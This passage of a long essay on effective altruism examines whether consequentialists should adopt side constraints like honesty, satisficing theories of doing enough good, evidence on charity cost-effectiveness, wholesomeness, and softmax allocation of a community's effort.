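This is mildly encouraging for EA. Karnofsky imagined a movement in which 20% of the utilitarians thought their theory didn't support honesty. If the other 80% were constrained maximisers facing the fundraisers' payoffs, they would do better by staying constrained as long as they recognised one another more than 2.25 times as often as the 20% fooled them. That seems achievable for people who work together for years.

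The argument also covers less of morality than it may appear to. Koons (1994) notes in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that it supports being trustworthy in exchanges but doesn't yet support justice, which also involves giving others a fair share of the benefits. A fundraiser could honour every agreement and still insist on unfair terms. In this model, she also gains nothing from being honest with people who can offer her nothing, such as the families who sleep under the nets. A consequentialist already cares about those families, but her reasons for being honest with them still allow exceptions.

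### Why not just pretend?

A commenter on the self-modification post asks why a consequentialist wouldn't simply pose as a deontologist. She would almost always act as a deontologist would, so she could have a deontologist's reputation and still make exceptions when it mattered. Parfit had raised the same objection to Gauthier, arguing that a selfish person does best to seem trustworthy without being so.

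Another commenter answers that pretending may not work, because people openly discuss their moral views. Even when they don't, others can pick up at least weak evidence about whether to trust them.

But weak evidence may not be enough. Suppose half of all fundraisers are constrained, *p* is 80%, and an average cheat fools honest partners 20% of the time. An honest fundraiser then averages $1,300, while one who pretends to be honest and fools a fraction *f* of honest partners averages $1,000 + $1,000 × *f*. Anyone who can fool more than 30% of them earns more by pretending. This gives bad liars a reason to become honest, but skilled liars, whom others most need to be constrained, have the least to gain from changing and a reason to keep practising deception.

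Gauthier at first replied that people are too translucent to get away with insincere promises. Parfit writes in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) that Gauthier later gave up the claim that we couldn't deceive others, and suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh what we lose by keeping promises we could have broken. Parfit asks what those benefits could be if insincere promises work just as well. He considers peace of mind and a good conscience, but doubts that they are enough for Gauthier's purposes.

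Pretending is harder to sustain than the fundraisers' example suggests, because the same people keep watching. If close colleagues have a 5% chance each month of seeing through a pretender, her chance of going undetected for five years is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Pretending, like steering, therefore works best on strangers. The post's claim covers only a society of peers whose motives are somewhat transparent, so it mostly holds despite the objection, though not for the best liars.

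### Whether motives change to order

One commenter compares self-modification to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is so large. You might accept that the belief would be useful but be unable to acquire it, because the way you normally weigh evidence leads you to disbelieve. Similarly, Bob may see that a horror of murder would be good for his practice and still not feel it.

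Parfit agrees that it is hard to adopt a belief only because it would be useful. He imagines a man with a fatal illness who pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist also has to make him forget the visit, or he would remember where the belief came from and know it was false. If self-modification meant coming to believe that lying is wrong whatever its consequences, a consequentialist might need similar treatment.

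Motives are easier to change than beliefs. Parfit lists some ordinary ways to change our motives, such as forming habits, changing jobs, moving house, reading certain books and having children. A woman who takes up running for her health can come to love it without forgetting why she started.

In practice, the post suggests, self-modification probably means leaning into common-sense moral intuitions, or at least not overriding them. It adds that most self-described consequentialists are probably wrong if they think they have no constraints, because their intuitions would stop them from deliberately hurting someone even if they had a consequentialist argument for it. Most people would therefore be keeping an aversion they grew up with, which is much easier than creating one, so the comparison with Pascal is much weaker.

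It's less clear how to make an aversion permanent. A commenter complains that the post doesn't explain this crucial step. Perhaps a constraint only needs to be slow to change. Parfit imagines Clare having to choose between saving her child's life and saving several strangers. Even if it would be better for her to stop loving her child, she couldn't do so in time to save the strangers, because deep motives take a long time to change. Likewise, an aversion to lying that would take years to wear off could outlast a temptation that lasts an afternoon. It offers less protection if someone spends those years reading moral philosophy, as a fair number of EA members do.

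Permanence can also be dangerous. Parfit considers whether outcomes might be best if everybody stopped believing consequentialism and forgot why. He thinks they probably wouldn't be, because circumstances change. If people no longer knew that they had adopted their morality for its effects, they wouldn't think to revise it even if it began to raise the risk of nuclear war. He suggests that, at most, it might be best if nearly everyone forgot, while a few people still believed consequentialism and kept convincing evidence of what had happened. They could produce this evidence if the new morality turned out to be disastrous.

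A commenter on the post thinks a passage from this discussion is especially relevant to EA. But a movement that relied on a few people to keep the secret would create a new problem with trust, because it would have deceived everyone else about the basis of their morality. A narrow constraint avoids most of this. For example, a surgeon's refusal to kill patients for their organs is so unlikely to cause a nuclear war that nobody needs a secret archive to guard against it. The broader and more unusual a constraint is, the riskier it is to make permanent.

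### Showing that the change is real

Even if Bob acquires a real horror of murder, he still has to convince his patients that it is real. One commenter suggests watching how people react when someone else breaks a rule. Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself may get angry at a lie, while someone who objects only to its effects may just disapprove, after a long chain of reasoning. Another commenter doubts this would tell the two apart, because consequentialists have feelings too, and a surgeon who thinks killing patients would ruin public trust in medicine could be just as upset by the idea.

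Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people with a real aversion to lying get visibly angry at a lie, as do 60% of those who avoid lying only for its effects. If you start out 50% confident that a colleague has the aversion, seeing her get angry raises your confidence to 60%, while seeing her stay calm lowers it to 20%. Calm is much stronger evidence than anger in this example, so a consequentialist who only ever discusses dishonesty in terms of its effects may give others more reason to doubt her aversion to lying than she realises.

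A long clean record is limited evidence that Bob has changed. It shows that he behaves well when someone might be watching, but he did that before he changed. His patients want to know what he would do if nobody could find out, and nobody sees what he does then. The best evidence probably comes from friends and colleagues, who see him in unguarded moments, when he is tired or joking or hasn't noticed that a question has a moral side.

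In Gauthier's model, someone who won't cross certain lines doesn't have to prove it beyond doubt. It's enough for such people to recognise one another a few times as often as they get fooled.

### When keeping the constraint costs most

Suppose Bob acquires the aversion, then meets the one case in 20 years where killing a patient would save five others and nobody would know. He refuses because he can't bring himself to do it. He was right to acquire the aversion, but it's less clear whether he is right to act on it now.

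Gauthier holds that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in your interests to have. If that's correct, it can be rational to keep a promise even when you know that keeping it will be worse for you. Parfit thinks this is a mistake, because it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

One of his examples builds on an idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational. But while it lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and it would be odd to call that rational just because taking the drug was.

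Another example involves two men on a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats. He enslaves the other man by threatening to blow up the island. Since both men can read each other perfectly, the slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the man with the bomb has a lapse of memory and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, and they both die. Parfit argues that becoming someone who ignores threats was a sensible gamble, but that it was irrational to die over a coconut.

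Gauthier once accepted that refusing to hand over the coconut was rational. He later held that a person needn't stick to a disposition once he knows that acquiring it made his life go worse. Parfit replied with a case in which ignoring threats saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has still been good for him overall, so even on Gauthier's revised view he should refuse to hand over the coconut and die.

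Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is still in your interests to have it. That version gives the right answer about the coconut, but Parfit thinks Gauthier would then lose his defence of promising. Being trustworthy helps you while you are making an agreement. Once the other person has done their part, you may do better to stop being trustworthy for long enough to break your promise. The traveller reaches this point when the driver drops him at his door.

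Parfit and Gauthier can agree that people should try to become trustworthy. They disagree about whether keeping a promise is rational when the time comes. This matters in practice because someone who stands at her door thinking it would be irrational to pay the driver has a reason to try to overcome her motive to pay, and sometimes she'll succeed. A driver who knows this will be less willing to pick her up.

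She would be more reliable if the change had altered what she wants. If she has come to care about keeping her word for its own sake, then she most wants to pay the driver, even though the money would have bought nets, and she has nothing to overcome. The self-modification post seems to have this in mind when it asks for a deep sense that the acts are right or wrong. But then she is no longer a consequentialist about promises, and by her old standard she'll sometimes make the world worse.

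The disposition not to kill that Parfit describes would limit that loss, since it gives way when killing would make things very much better. Patients could probably accept a surgeon who would kill only to save a whole city. But a constraint with a threshold gives people a reason to persuade themselves that they have reached it. Someone who thinks the future of humanity may depend on their project can believe the stakes are that high even in a fairly ordinary week, so the threshold may do very little to restrain them.

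### A trick or a fair bargain

One commenter had two conflicting reactions to the proposal. The more vivid one was that it's "incredibly off-putting". The commenter compared consequentialists who follow it to charismatic sociopaths who copy other people's behaviour in pursuit of hidden goals, and to Andy Bernard in the television comedy *The Office*. The other was that consequentialists are offering the rest of society a bargain. The two sides may want different things, perhaps only in extreme cases, but they can agree to work on shared problems and avoid fights in which everyone predictably loses.

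The first description fits people who pretend much better than it fits someone whose motives have really changed, because that person no longer has a hidden goal in the area the constraint covers. Parents teach their children to be honest partly because honest people tend to do better in life, and few people would hold that against the adults those children become.

Still, the feeling of revulsion matters, because the proposal depends on how other people react. If patients learn that Bob cultivated his horror of murder to attract them, and go to Andrew anyway, Bob has gained nothing. Kulveit's test, whether a method still works once everyone knows about it, applies here too. The reasoning in the post is public, so a consequentialist who follows it should expect some of her peers to know why she did. She has to hope they'll care more about how deeply she holds the constraint than about how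 she came to hold it.

The comparison with a bargain is fairer, but society can't enforce the terms. Other people give their trust first, and their only security is that the consequentialist can't easily change back. If the change were easy to reverse, the arrangement would be more like a trial period.

Which commitments are worth making also depends on what other people reward. Parfit points out that if everyone could read everyone else's motives and acted only in their own interests, a person would gain by becoming someone who always carries out threats. Such a person could demand the largest share of every joint project, or enslave the others, as the man with the bomb did. The same reasoning supports keeping promises, so it doesn't favour moral commitments over vicious ones. A consequentialist would at least count the harm to the people she threatened, whereas a purely selfish maximiser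 would be deterred only if he expected his victims to stop giving in.

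## Doing enough good, with other values alongside

A consequentialist who accepts side constraints still tries to do as much good as the constraints allow. Another kind of remedy weakens the goal, so that a person aims to do enough good, or to do good alongside other things.

Suppose the fundraiser stops maximising donations and aims for $40,000, the cost of all the nets her charity can hand out this year. The accurate letter brings in $40,000, so she has no reason to exaggerate. But if it would bring in only $35,000, exaggerating would close the gap, so a target removes the temptation only when she can reach it honestly. The target also doesn't rule out the exaggerated letter, since the $50,000 that letter brings in is more than enough.

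### From saving time to settling for less

Satisficing means accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon described it in 1956 as a way to save time and effort in searching. Chappell (2019) points out in *Willpower Satisficing* that this is in effect a way of maximising. If checking one more charity takes a day and will probably improve the choice by less than the day is worth, a maximiser would also stop checking.

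In 1984, Michael Slote proposed a more radical idea, a version of consequentialism in which an act is permissible if its outcome is either the best available or good enough. He hoped this would fit common sense better than maximising, which makes it wrong to go to the cinema whenever the time or money could do more good elsewhere. In the lectures *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, he also applies the idea to self-interest, arguing that people can rationally choose what is good enough for them over what is better. His examples include refusing a snack that would do you good and accepting less than the highest offer for your house. The people in these examples know about the better option and decline it, so they aren't settling for less to save search time.

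### Stopping short with a reason and without one

In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker describes two characters who settle for less than the best. Mary wants as much good as she can get, but sometimes takes less because she also values something else, such as another person's rights. Suzy takes less because she only wants enough. Both know exactly what their options are and how they rank, so neither settles out of ignorance.

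Tucker lists four familiar reasons to settle for good enough, as Mary does. There may be no best option, as when a genie offers her any level of wellbeing she names. She may want to favour her family over strangers. She may be pursuing two goods that nobody can weigh against each other, so that getting the most of one means accepting less of the other. Or the best option may break a side constraint.

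Suzy has no such reason. On Tucker's strict definition, she must want what is good enough purely for its own sake. Someone who has learned to be content with enough because contented people achieve more over a lifetime doesn't qualify, since their ultimate aim is still to maximise.

Tucker finds no existing argument that supports stopping short as Suzy does. Slote's house seller could easily be like Mary, settling because holding out for more would feel greedy. A popular objection to Suzy's choice is that there is always some reason to choose the better of two options, so she needs an opposing reason to justify choosing the worse one. Tucker has some sympathy for Suzy and argues that this objection and two others fail, but he calls the result a stalemate.

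The difference matters to anyone relying on Mary or Suzy. Suppose each has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, then learns that a charity needs volunteers that day and that volunteering would do more good. Mary helps her friend because promises matter to her. Suzy may help her friend if that leaves the world good enough by her standard, but if it doesn't, she goes to the charity. Most of the EA proposals for moderation describe people like Mary.

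### Preventing good for nothing

If morality requires only that we do enough good, it apparently allows us to prevent any good beyond that. Suppose a lorry is about to deliver 100 nets to a village, and Suzy thinks 80 would be enough. She would then be allowed to phone the driver and cancel 20, even though this benefits nobody. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of the theory and argues that all of them permit acts like this, in which someone brings about a worse outcome to prevent a better one.

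In a nastier example from Tim Mulgan, a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. You could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander so that his body falls there. Shooting him saves ten people and kills one, which achieves about 90% of the possible good. If 90% is enough, satisficing permits you to shoot him. Slater (2023), in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, notes that a satisficer accused of condoning murder can't even reply, as a maximiser could, that the murder led to the best outcome.

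Chappell tries to repair the theory by limiting the willpower that morality can reasonably demand of you in a given situation to some amount, *X*. An act is permissible if you could not do more good with *X* willpower, or with as much willpower as the act itself takes. You may therefore do less than the best only to spare yourself effort beyond *X*. Suzy is not permitted to cancel the nets, because leaving the driver alone takes no effort and does more good.

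The rule also handles a case from Joe Horton, in which a collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can save one or both, but the building will crush your arms either way. Most people would say you may stay outside, since the sacrifice is so large. But if you go in, you must save both, because saving the second child requires no further sacrifice.

Chappell measures burdens in willpower because the same financial loss can be easy or hard to accept. Giving away a large part of your savings is hard if you have never considered it. It would be easier to let the transfer go through if you had set it up while sleepwalking and got used to the idea in a dream. Chappell sets *X* by asking when blame is fitting, so that someone who won't make even that much effort shows too little concern for others.

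Slater replies with a variation on the trolley case. Suppose morality doesn't require any effort from you, and pushing the sandbag takes slightly more willpower than shooting the bystander. Shooting him is then the best you can do without the extra effort, so it's permissible again. Chappell had suggested that *X* should rise when slightly more effort would do far more good. Weber (2025) objects in *When Enough Is Not Enough* that Chappell doesn't explain how it would do so.

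Weber's paper, which the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* published in October 2025, drops the fixed limit and compares what you gain with what it costs you. For a better but more burdensome option *a* and an alternative *b*, the test is

(good done by *a* − good done by *b*) / (burden of *a* − burden of *b*)

You are not permitted to choose *b* if this ratio is high enough, or if a better option is no more burdensome than *b*. Weber doesn't say how high the ratio must be. The table applies the test to three cases, with invented numbers and a required ratio of 5.

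| The better option | Extra good | Extra burden | Ratio | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking spare flowers to a neighbour in bad weather | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Pushing the sandbag, not shooting the bystander | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Letting a full train run you over, not blowing it up | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Yes |

Chappell's rule would require you to deliver the flowers, since that takes very little effort, but would allow you to blow up the train, since letting it kill you would take a great deal of effort. Weber thinks common sense gives the opposite answer in both cases, which seems right.

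A fixed ratio can still demand a great deal. If €50 saves a life and you ought to give the first €50, the same argument seems to apply to each further €50 until you have nothing left. Weber accepts that there is no absolute limit, but points out that giving becomes more burdensome as you have less money left. If the burden is proportional to the share of your remaining money that you give, €50 is ten times as burdensome when you have €3,000 left as when you have €30,000.

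These repairs handle promises badly. The altruist from earlier promised a driver $500 for rescuing her from the desert. Once home, she can pay the driver or spend the money on nets. She loses $500 either way. If both acts also take the same willpower, she acts wrongly by Chappell's rule and Weber's if she pays the driver, because the nets do more good. Slote's cruder rule permits her to pay if the outcome is good enough, though it also permits her not to. Weber notes that other moral theories could use the ratio with their own measure of what is at stake, which might include keeping one's word. But then her concern for promises, rather than the ratio, would protect the driver.

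Satisficing of this kind also leaves maximising in place as an ideal. Chappell thinks that in one sense of "ought", people ought to do what is best, because they have most reason to do it, while another sense determines what they can be blamed for. *Deontic pluralism* (2019) argues that maximising and satisficing views are therefore compatible. Someone who accepts both can stop early without deserving blame. But if she has energy to spare, she still has most reason to keep going, and her friends have as much cause for concern as before.

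### "A lot of good" in place of "the most"

In late 2022, a recent philosophy graduate proposed on the EA Forum that the movement tell people to "do a lot of good" instead of "do the most good". The main argument starts from the principle that people can't be obliged to do the impossible. To do the most good, they would have to know which act would do the most good, and they can't know this. They should therefore choose acts they can be reasonably sure will do a lot of good.

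This argument is weaker than it seems, because most maximisers ask only that people choose the option with the best prospects. A doctor can do that without knowing which treatment will turn out best. The proposal makes a more convincing case that EA's projects have become hard to compare. Rescuing chicks from factory farms and deflecting asteroids have no common measure of success. A campaigner also can't easily tell whether a company changed its policy because of the campaign or a newspaper article. The proposal doesn't specify whether EA should compare only projects with the same goal or care much less about measurement in general.

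It also argues that, as a matter of tactics, a consequentialist should recommend the second best of three acts to a friend who certainly won't choose the best. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge 10% of their income, asks for less than some of its supporters think the rich should give. Campaigners for a meat-free Monday often want people to give up meat altogether. These requests are honest if the people making them are open about what they believe. But a donor who pledges 10% may well feel steered if they later learn that the organiser secretly thought 50% was the moral minimum.

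To argue that EA doesn't require maximising at all, Manheim uses a two-part definition by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. EA means first working out how to do the most good with given resources, then using the findings to *try to improve the world*. The first part concerns only the resources someone has set aside for doing good, and the second doesn't mention a maximum.

Manheim thinks EA has lost members and skills because of its maximising outlook. Few people are suited to the handful of careers that look best, and the rest may conclude that the movement has no use for them. Some people took jobs in 2014 to earn money to donate when they might have become computer science professors by 2022, so EA later lacked researchers it turned out to want. Manheim would prefer giving to be more like exercise or saving for retirement, which most people think sensible and few try to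 maximise. Specialists such as the charity evaluator GiveWell could look for the best opportunities, as fund managers look for the best returns.

A larger, less committed movement could easily raise more money than a smaller, more committed one. Suppose 1,000 students will each earn $50,000 a year. If a demanding movement persuades 10 of them to give 10%, it raises $50,000 a year. If a relaxed one persuades 250 to give 1%, it raises $125,000. The demanding movement then does more good only if its money goes to charities that are more than two and a half times as effective.

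One commenter replied that "maximising" often means only that saving another life matters just as much after you have saved a hundred. Manheim said the post was aimed at a different idea, the demand to do only the best thing and not lesser good things. People can hold the commenter's view without abandoning a useful project because a better one exists, but the view sets no point at which they have done enough.

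### When the best option is far ahead

The case for settling for a good enough option is weakest when a few options are much better than the rest. Suppose the value of different projects follows a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. Most projects then do a modest amount of good and a few do far more. If the median is 1 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is also 1, a project at the 90th percentile is worth 3.6 and one at the 99th is worth 10.2. Two projects at the 90th percentile, worth 7.2 together, therefore do less good than one at the 99th.

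If the values themselves form a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the same two percentiles are worth 1.26 and 1.47. Someone who settles for the 90th percentile loses only about 14% of what the 99th would have achieved, compared with 65% in the lognormal case.

The spread also determines how long a maximiser should search. Suppose you look at projects one at a time, and each look uses up 0.28 units of good. In the lognormal case, the best policy on average is to accept the first project worth at least 3.6. If each look uses up only 0.05 units, that threshold rises to 10.2. In the bell-curve case, with 0.28 units used per look, the threshold is about 0.73, which roughly nine projects in ten exceed. Simon's kind of satisficing can therefore involve very high standards if the options vary enough.

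80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) collects data on that question. One study compared 107 health programmes in developing countries. For every $1,000, the median programme saved 5 years of healthy life, the mean was 23, and the top 2.5% averaged 250. Across the larger datasets, which include climate policy and American social programmes, the top 2.5% were about 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. The gap was smaller among British education programmes, where the top 2.5% were only 2.2 times as cost-effective as the mean.

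Measurement error inflates these differences, because the programmes at the top of a list are partly there by luck. The 107-programme study estimated that mosquito nets saved 90 years of healthy life per $1,000. GiveWell's 2022 estimate implied about 6. Donors had used up some of the best opportunities by then, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of the fall to errors in the original estimates. It guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable programmes in a field are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, with the lower end more likely.

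That range matters a great deal for satisficing. The table shows what it implies if the true values are lognormal and the median programme is worth 1.

| Top 2.5% compared with the mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Two at the 90th against one at the 99th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 | 3.4 | Two do more good |
| 6.7 times (the example above) | 3.6 | 10.2 | One does more good |
| 10 times | 5.2 | 19.9 | One does more good |

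The break-even point is about 3.9 times. If the lower end of the range is right, two very good programmes can together do more good than one of the best in the same field. 80,000 Hours expects the spread to be another 2 to 10 times wider when hard-to-measure work such as research and lobbying is included, but this estimate is mostly an impression.

*Charity cost-effectiveness really does follow a power law* analyses 93 health programmes from a later edition of the same source and finds a heavier tail. The estimates fit a power law with an exponent of 1.11, which would make a programme at the 99th percentile about 8 times as cost-effective as one at the 90th. They also fit a lognormal distribution, and 93 programmes are too few to tell which is correct. Assuming a power law, simulations suggest that if the estimates are typically off by 50%, the true exponent is about 1.15 and the ratio is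 still 7.4. If they are typically off by 100%, the exponent is about 1.8 and the ratio falls to 3.6, so the best programmes keep about half their advantage.

The differences are larger between countries and causes. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by the wellbeing they produce per dollar, has ranked 27 charities and programmes. Its top five were 66 times as cost-effective as the average British charity on the list. The best charity was 916 times as cost-effective as the worst one with a full evaluation, though estimates at the two ends of a ranking tend to have the largest errors. Some of the gap comes from differences in cost, since a course of therapy costs about $1,200 in Britain and a similar group programme in Uganda costs about $45. Members of the public guessed that the best charity was only 3 times as good as the average one.

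Others who compare charities are more cautious. Tomasik, in an essay on the EA Forum, suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and probably by less than 5 times within a field. Giving What We Can used to claim that the best charities are often "100x better than others". *New Giving What We Can page on comparing charities* explains that the organisation now prefers to tell donors they can often have 100 times more impact by giving to the best charities, because the old wording may have caused misconceptions. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell reports that it guards against the optimiser's curse mostly by adjusting key inputs sceptically, though it sees room for improvement.

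This evidence is a strong reason not to settle too easily when choosing *where* to give. A donor with $1,000 can usually choose a better charity at no extra cost, so even Chappell's and Weber's rules will often require her to do so. Weber allows a donor to favour research into a disease that her mother worked on if the alternative is only slightly better. The evidence is much less useful for deciding *how much* she should give, since each extra dollar is a bigger sacrifice than the last.

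Unequal payoffs also make dishonesty more tempting. In the earlier example of a hundred fundraisers sharing a pool of donors, one who cared about everybody's results would exaggerate if she thought her charity did more than about 2.5 times as much good per dollar as the others. The corrected estimate for the best programmes, 3 to 10 times the mean, is still above that threshold, so even a fundraiser with accurate figures might lie unless she values something besides the total good done.

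### How much moderation EA already has

Karnofsky thinks EA works best with a lot of moderation and pluralism. He thinks most members already practise both, although their writing often sounds more single-minded than the way they live. He describes a typical member as someone who works for an organisation with an unusually important mission, donates an unusual amount, perhaps avoids meat, and otherwise lives much as they would have anyway.

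Ordinary decency relies on many habits that make people good in different ways, and Karnofsky doubts that any objective and method of calculation could reliably reproduce them all. He thinks someone who tried to derive every action from one objective would be at high risk of becoming a bad friend who refuses to help when it's inconvenient, or a narrow thinker who takes no interest in anything without an obvious use. He also worries about circles in which people show off how extreme and self-sacrificing they are willing to be.

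Koehler disagreed, arguing that EA members face more pressure towards moderation than towards extremes. Members want normal families and hobbies, and the movement wants to look less strange to people it hopes to work with. Being badly wrong also feels less excusable when others didn't make the same mistake. Koehler saw fewer and weaker pressures towards extremes, mainly the wish to seem hardcore or interesting and EA's appeal to people who follow arguments wherever they lead. Koehler thought members should guard against bad maximising without forgetting what is important about maximising.

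Neither had measurements, and both could be right. The average member may feel far more pressure to be normal than to be extreme, while a few hardly feel the pressure to be normal. Those few would be enough to cause trouble, because one organiser in 20 can run a misleading campaign that discredits the other 19. People who already give little may also take a general call for moderation as permission to give less, while those who most need to hear it may see it as a lack of commitment.

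Advice to be moderate also needs to specify which other values to balance against doing good, and how much weight to give each. Otherwise, the fundraiser could consider herself moderate because she exaggerates only a little.

### Wholesomeness and its drawbacks

Cotton-Barratt's *On Wholesomeness* suggests a way to decide. Acting wholesomely means paying attention to the whole of a situation, including the parts that have no place in your plan, and using your emotions to notice when something is off. Some unwholesomeness is unavoidable. The essays recommend treating it as a wise parent treats a child who is hurting others, without ignoring it or recoiling from it.

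Cotton-Barratt illustrates the idea with restaurant tips. Under a simplistic version of EA, you might leave almost nothing, because a good charity would make far better use of the money. Under a wholesome version, you tip normally, then give a lot of what is left to the most effective causes. Spending everything on your own neighbourhood also stops feeling wholesome once you know how much you could help distant strangers.

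The main argument for this approach is that explicit calculations are fragile. Suppose an organiser estimates that a misleading recruitment campaign would do 40 units of good by attracting students and 100 units of harm by losing trust. If she misplaces a decimal point, the 40 becomes 400 and the campaign looks worthwhile. Her discomfort about misleading students doesn't depend on the decimal point, so it might prompt her to check the calculation. Cotton-Barratt finds this fragility more worrying in a community where everyone acts on their own calculations, because some of those calculations will be badly wrong.

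Wholesomeness can also spread. People notice new problems more easily when there are few existing ones, and they object more readily when others share their standards. Cotton-Barratt therefore advises people to behave a little better than is normal around them, since behaving much better can look like making a fuss about nothing.

Cotton-Barratt worries that a group which prizes wholesomeness may become sanctimonious. Its members may hide the parts of themselves that don't fit, so the group learns less about its problems. Others may leave or never join, and one reader said they had friends who avoided EA for this reason. Cotton-Barratt suggests being stricter with institutions than with individuals, and not celebrating individual wholesomeness too much.

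Cotton-Barratt's biggest worry about wholesomeness is that it could hold back visionaries, who have to think about a world that doesn't exist yet. Someone who is always tending to what is already there may never imagine replacing it. A person living under a wholly unjust system may be right to support a revolution, even though it disrupts much that currently works. Cotton-Barratt would encourage wholesomeness in general but let some people ignore it while they think. When they act, they should consider both the world as it is and the world as it could be. This is sensible, but Cotton-Barratt admits that well-meaning people sometimes make large and damaging mistakes in balancing the two.

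The concept may also be too flexible to restrain anyone. One reader found Cotton-Barratt's use of "wholesome" far from its normal English meaning. If new arguments can change what feels wholesome, as they do for the person who stops giving only to neighbours, they could also make a broken promise feel wholesome. Cotton-Barratt wants the feeling to take account of urgency, so a person who believes everything depends on the next few months may feel little discomfort about cutting corners.

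Feelings are probably a better guide to some decisions than to others. People intuitively guess that the best charity is 3 times as good as the average one, which seems far too low, at least for comparisons between rich and poor countries. But most people have years of practice at noticing when a friend feels used or an explanation sounds evasive, and they get feedback on those judgements sooner than on a donation overseas. That favours calculating where money should go and using ordinary moral sense to decide how to treat people.

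Cotton-Barratt worked on the project to run Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, as a venue for EA events. He set it up within an existing charity because that was quicker than founding a new one. He still thinks the project was wholesome at heart, but remembers feeling that it needed proper governance and deciding to leave that until later.

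## Searching less hard for the best option

Aiming for enough and acting wholesomely both change a person's goal. A maximiser could instead keep the same goal but change how they choose between options. *We can do better than argmax* proposes that the EA community spread its effort over several good options, and AI researchers have designed agents that don't always choose the highest-ranked one.

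### The trouble with going all in

Argmax is the mathematical name for picking whatever scores highest. Leech and Kulveit use it for a common way of choosing causes in EA, which is listing perhaps 50, estimating how important, tractable and neglected each is, and giving massive resources to the one that scores highest. They think this works pretty well for global health and easily beats doing whatever your teachers said you were good at. But it works only if you are allocating a small amount, your estimates aren't changing fast, and you already know all the options.

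Leech and Kulveit have three complaints about using it more widely. The first is "monomania", where a single option gets everything. If everyone follows the same ranking without coordinating, people crowd into one field faster than mentors and managers become available, and many turn out to be a poor fit. The second is "stuckness", where nothing is left over for exploring, so the community may never learn that a cause it ranked low, or didn't list, was better. The third is "flickering", where two options are nearly tied and people switch between them with each bit of news. Leech and Kulveit have seen people lose years this way. Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, made its funding pledges slow to change, partly to build trust.

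Monomania can also make people less honest. People who work on something other than the top cause feel they have to justify it, and Leech and Kulveit think they often do this by manipulating their own beliefs. For example, they might persuade themselves that advanced AI is further away than they would otherwise think, so that their own cause looks more urgent. A community that openly wanted some people working on its second and third choices would remove this pressure.

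### How softmax spreads the weight

The post's alternative is softmax, which gives every option some weight, but more to those with higher scores. Someone choosing restaurants by argmax eats at the best one every night. With softmax, they might go there 70% of the time, to the second best 20% of the time, and to the others less often.

If option *i* has score *sᵢ*, its weight is proportional to exp(*sᵢ*/*T*). Dividing by the total for all the options makes the weights add up to 100%. The "temperature", *T*, sets how evenly the weight spreads. The table shows the result for three options that score 3, 2 and 1.

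| Temperature | Scores 3 | Scores 2 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| *T* = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| *T* = 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

Leech and Kulveit suggest starting at a high temperature, seeing how each option turns out, and lowering the temperature as the community learns more. The community would try almost everything at first and end up close to argmax.

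Softmax also reduces flickering. Suppose 100 people are choosing between two causes that score 3.0 and 2.9, and new evidence raises the second to 3.1. Under argmax, all 100 should switch. Under softmax at *T* = 1, the split goes from about 52 and 48 to about 48 and 52, so only about five need to switch. The post's FAQ includes the objection that flickering should return as softmax approaches argmax, although the question mixes up high and low temperature. The answer assumes a middling temperature for now and accepts that some stickiness in individual careers is good for the community.

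### Why a lone donor is different

The proposal is for a whole community, which can use up the best opportunities in a field. A single donor with $1,000 hardly changes how much good the next dollar will do, so she may as well give it all to the best charity she can find.

Suppose *n* people working on cause A do 3√*n* units of good, and *n* people working on cause B do 2√*n*. The first person does more good in A, so if 100 people all follow that ranking, they all choose A and achieve 30 units. The best split, about 69 in A and 31 in B, achieves 36.1. Softmax with scores of 3 and 2 and *T* = 1 puts 73 in A and 27 in B, which achieves 36.0, and even at *T* = 10 the total is 35.5. When returns diminish like this, dividing people between the causes matters much more than finding the exact split.

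Returns don't always diminish, though. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post imagined having several good plans for a nuclear bomb but only enough uranium for one. Dividing the uranium between them guarantees that they all fail. Similarly, if each cause in the example above needed 80 people to achieve anything, softmax at *T* = 1 would leave them all with too few.

Covid is the post's main practical example. In early 2020, Kulveit was working on the pandemic response, when the options were unclear and it was possible to influence what a whole government did. He kept revising his estimates of the options and gave extra weight to options that would teach him something. He was happy with the results, but sometimes had trouble explaining his approach to people used to looking for the single best option.

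The post argues that no single measure was enough to deal with Covid, and that the countries that did best adopted many measures and carried them out well. As an invented example, suppose each infected person infects three others, and each of five measures cuts transmission by 20%. Together, the measures reduce the number of people each person infects to 3 × 0.8^5, or about 0.98, and the epidemic slowly shrinks. If a government instead puts all its effort into one measure and doubles its effect to 40%, each person still infects 1.8 others and the epidemic grows.

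This is a good argument for combining measures when their effects multiply. It is weaker evidence for softmax, because an adviser who knew that the effects multiply could have picked the combination by argmax. Also, no one ran the same crisis with a different adviser for comparison.

### Would a better argmax do the same?

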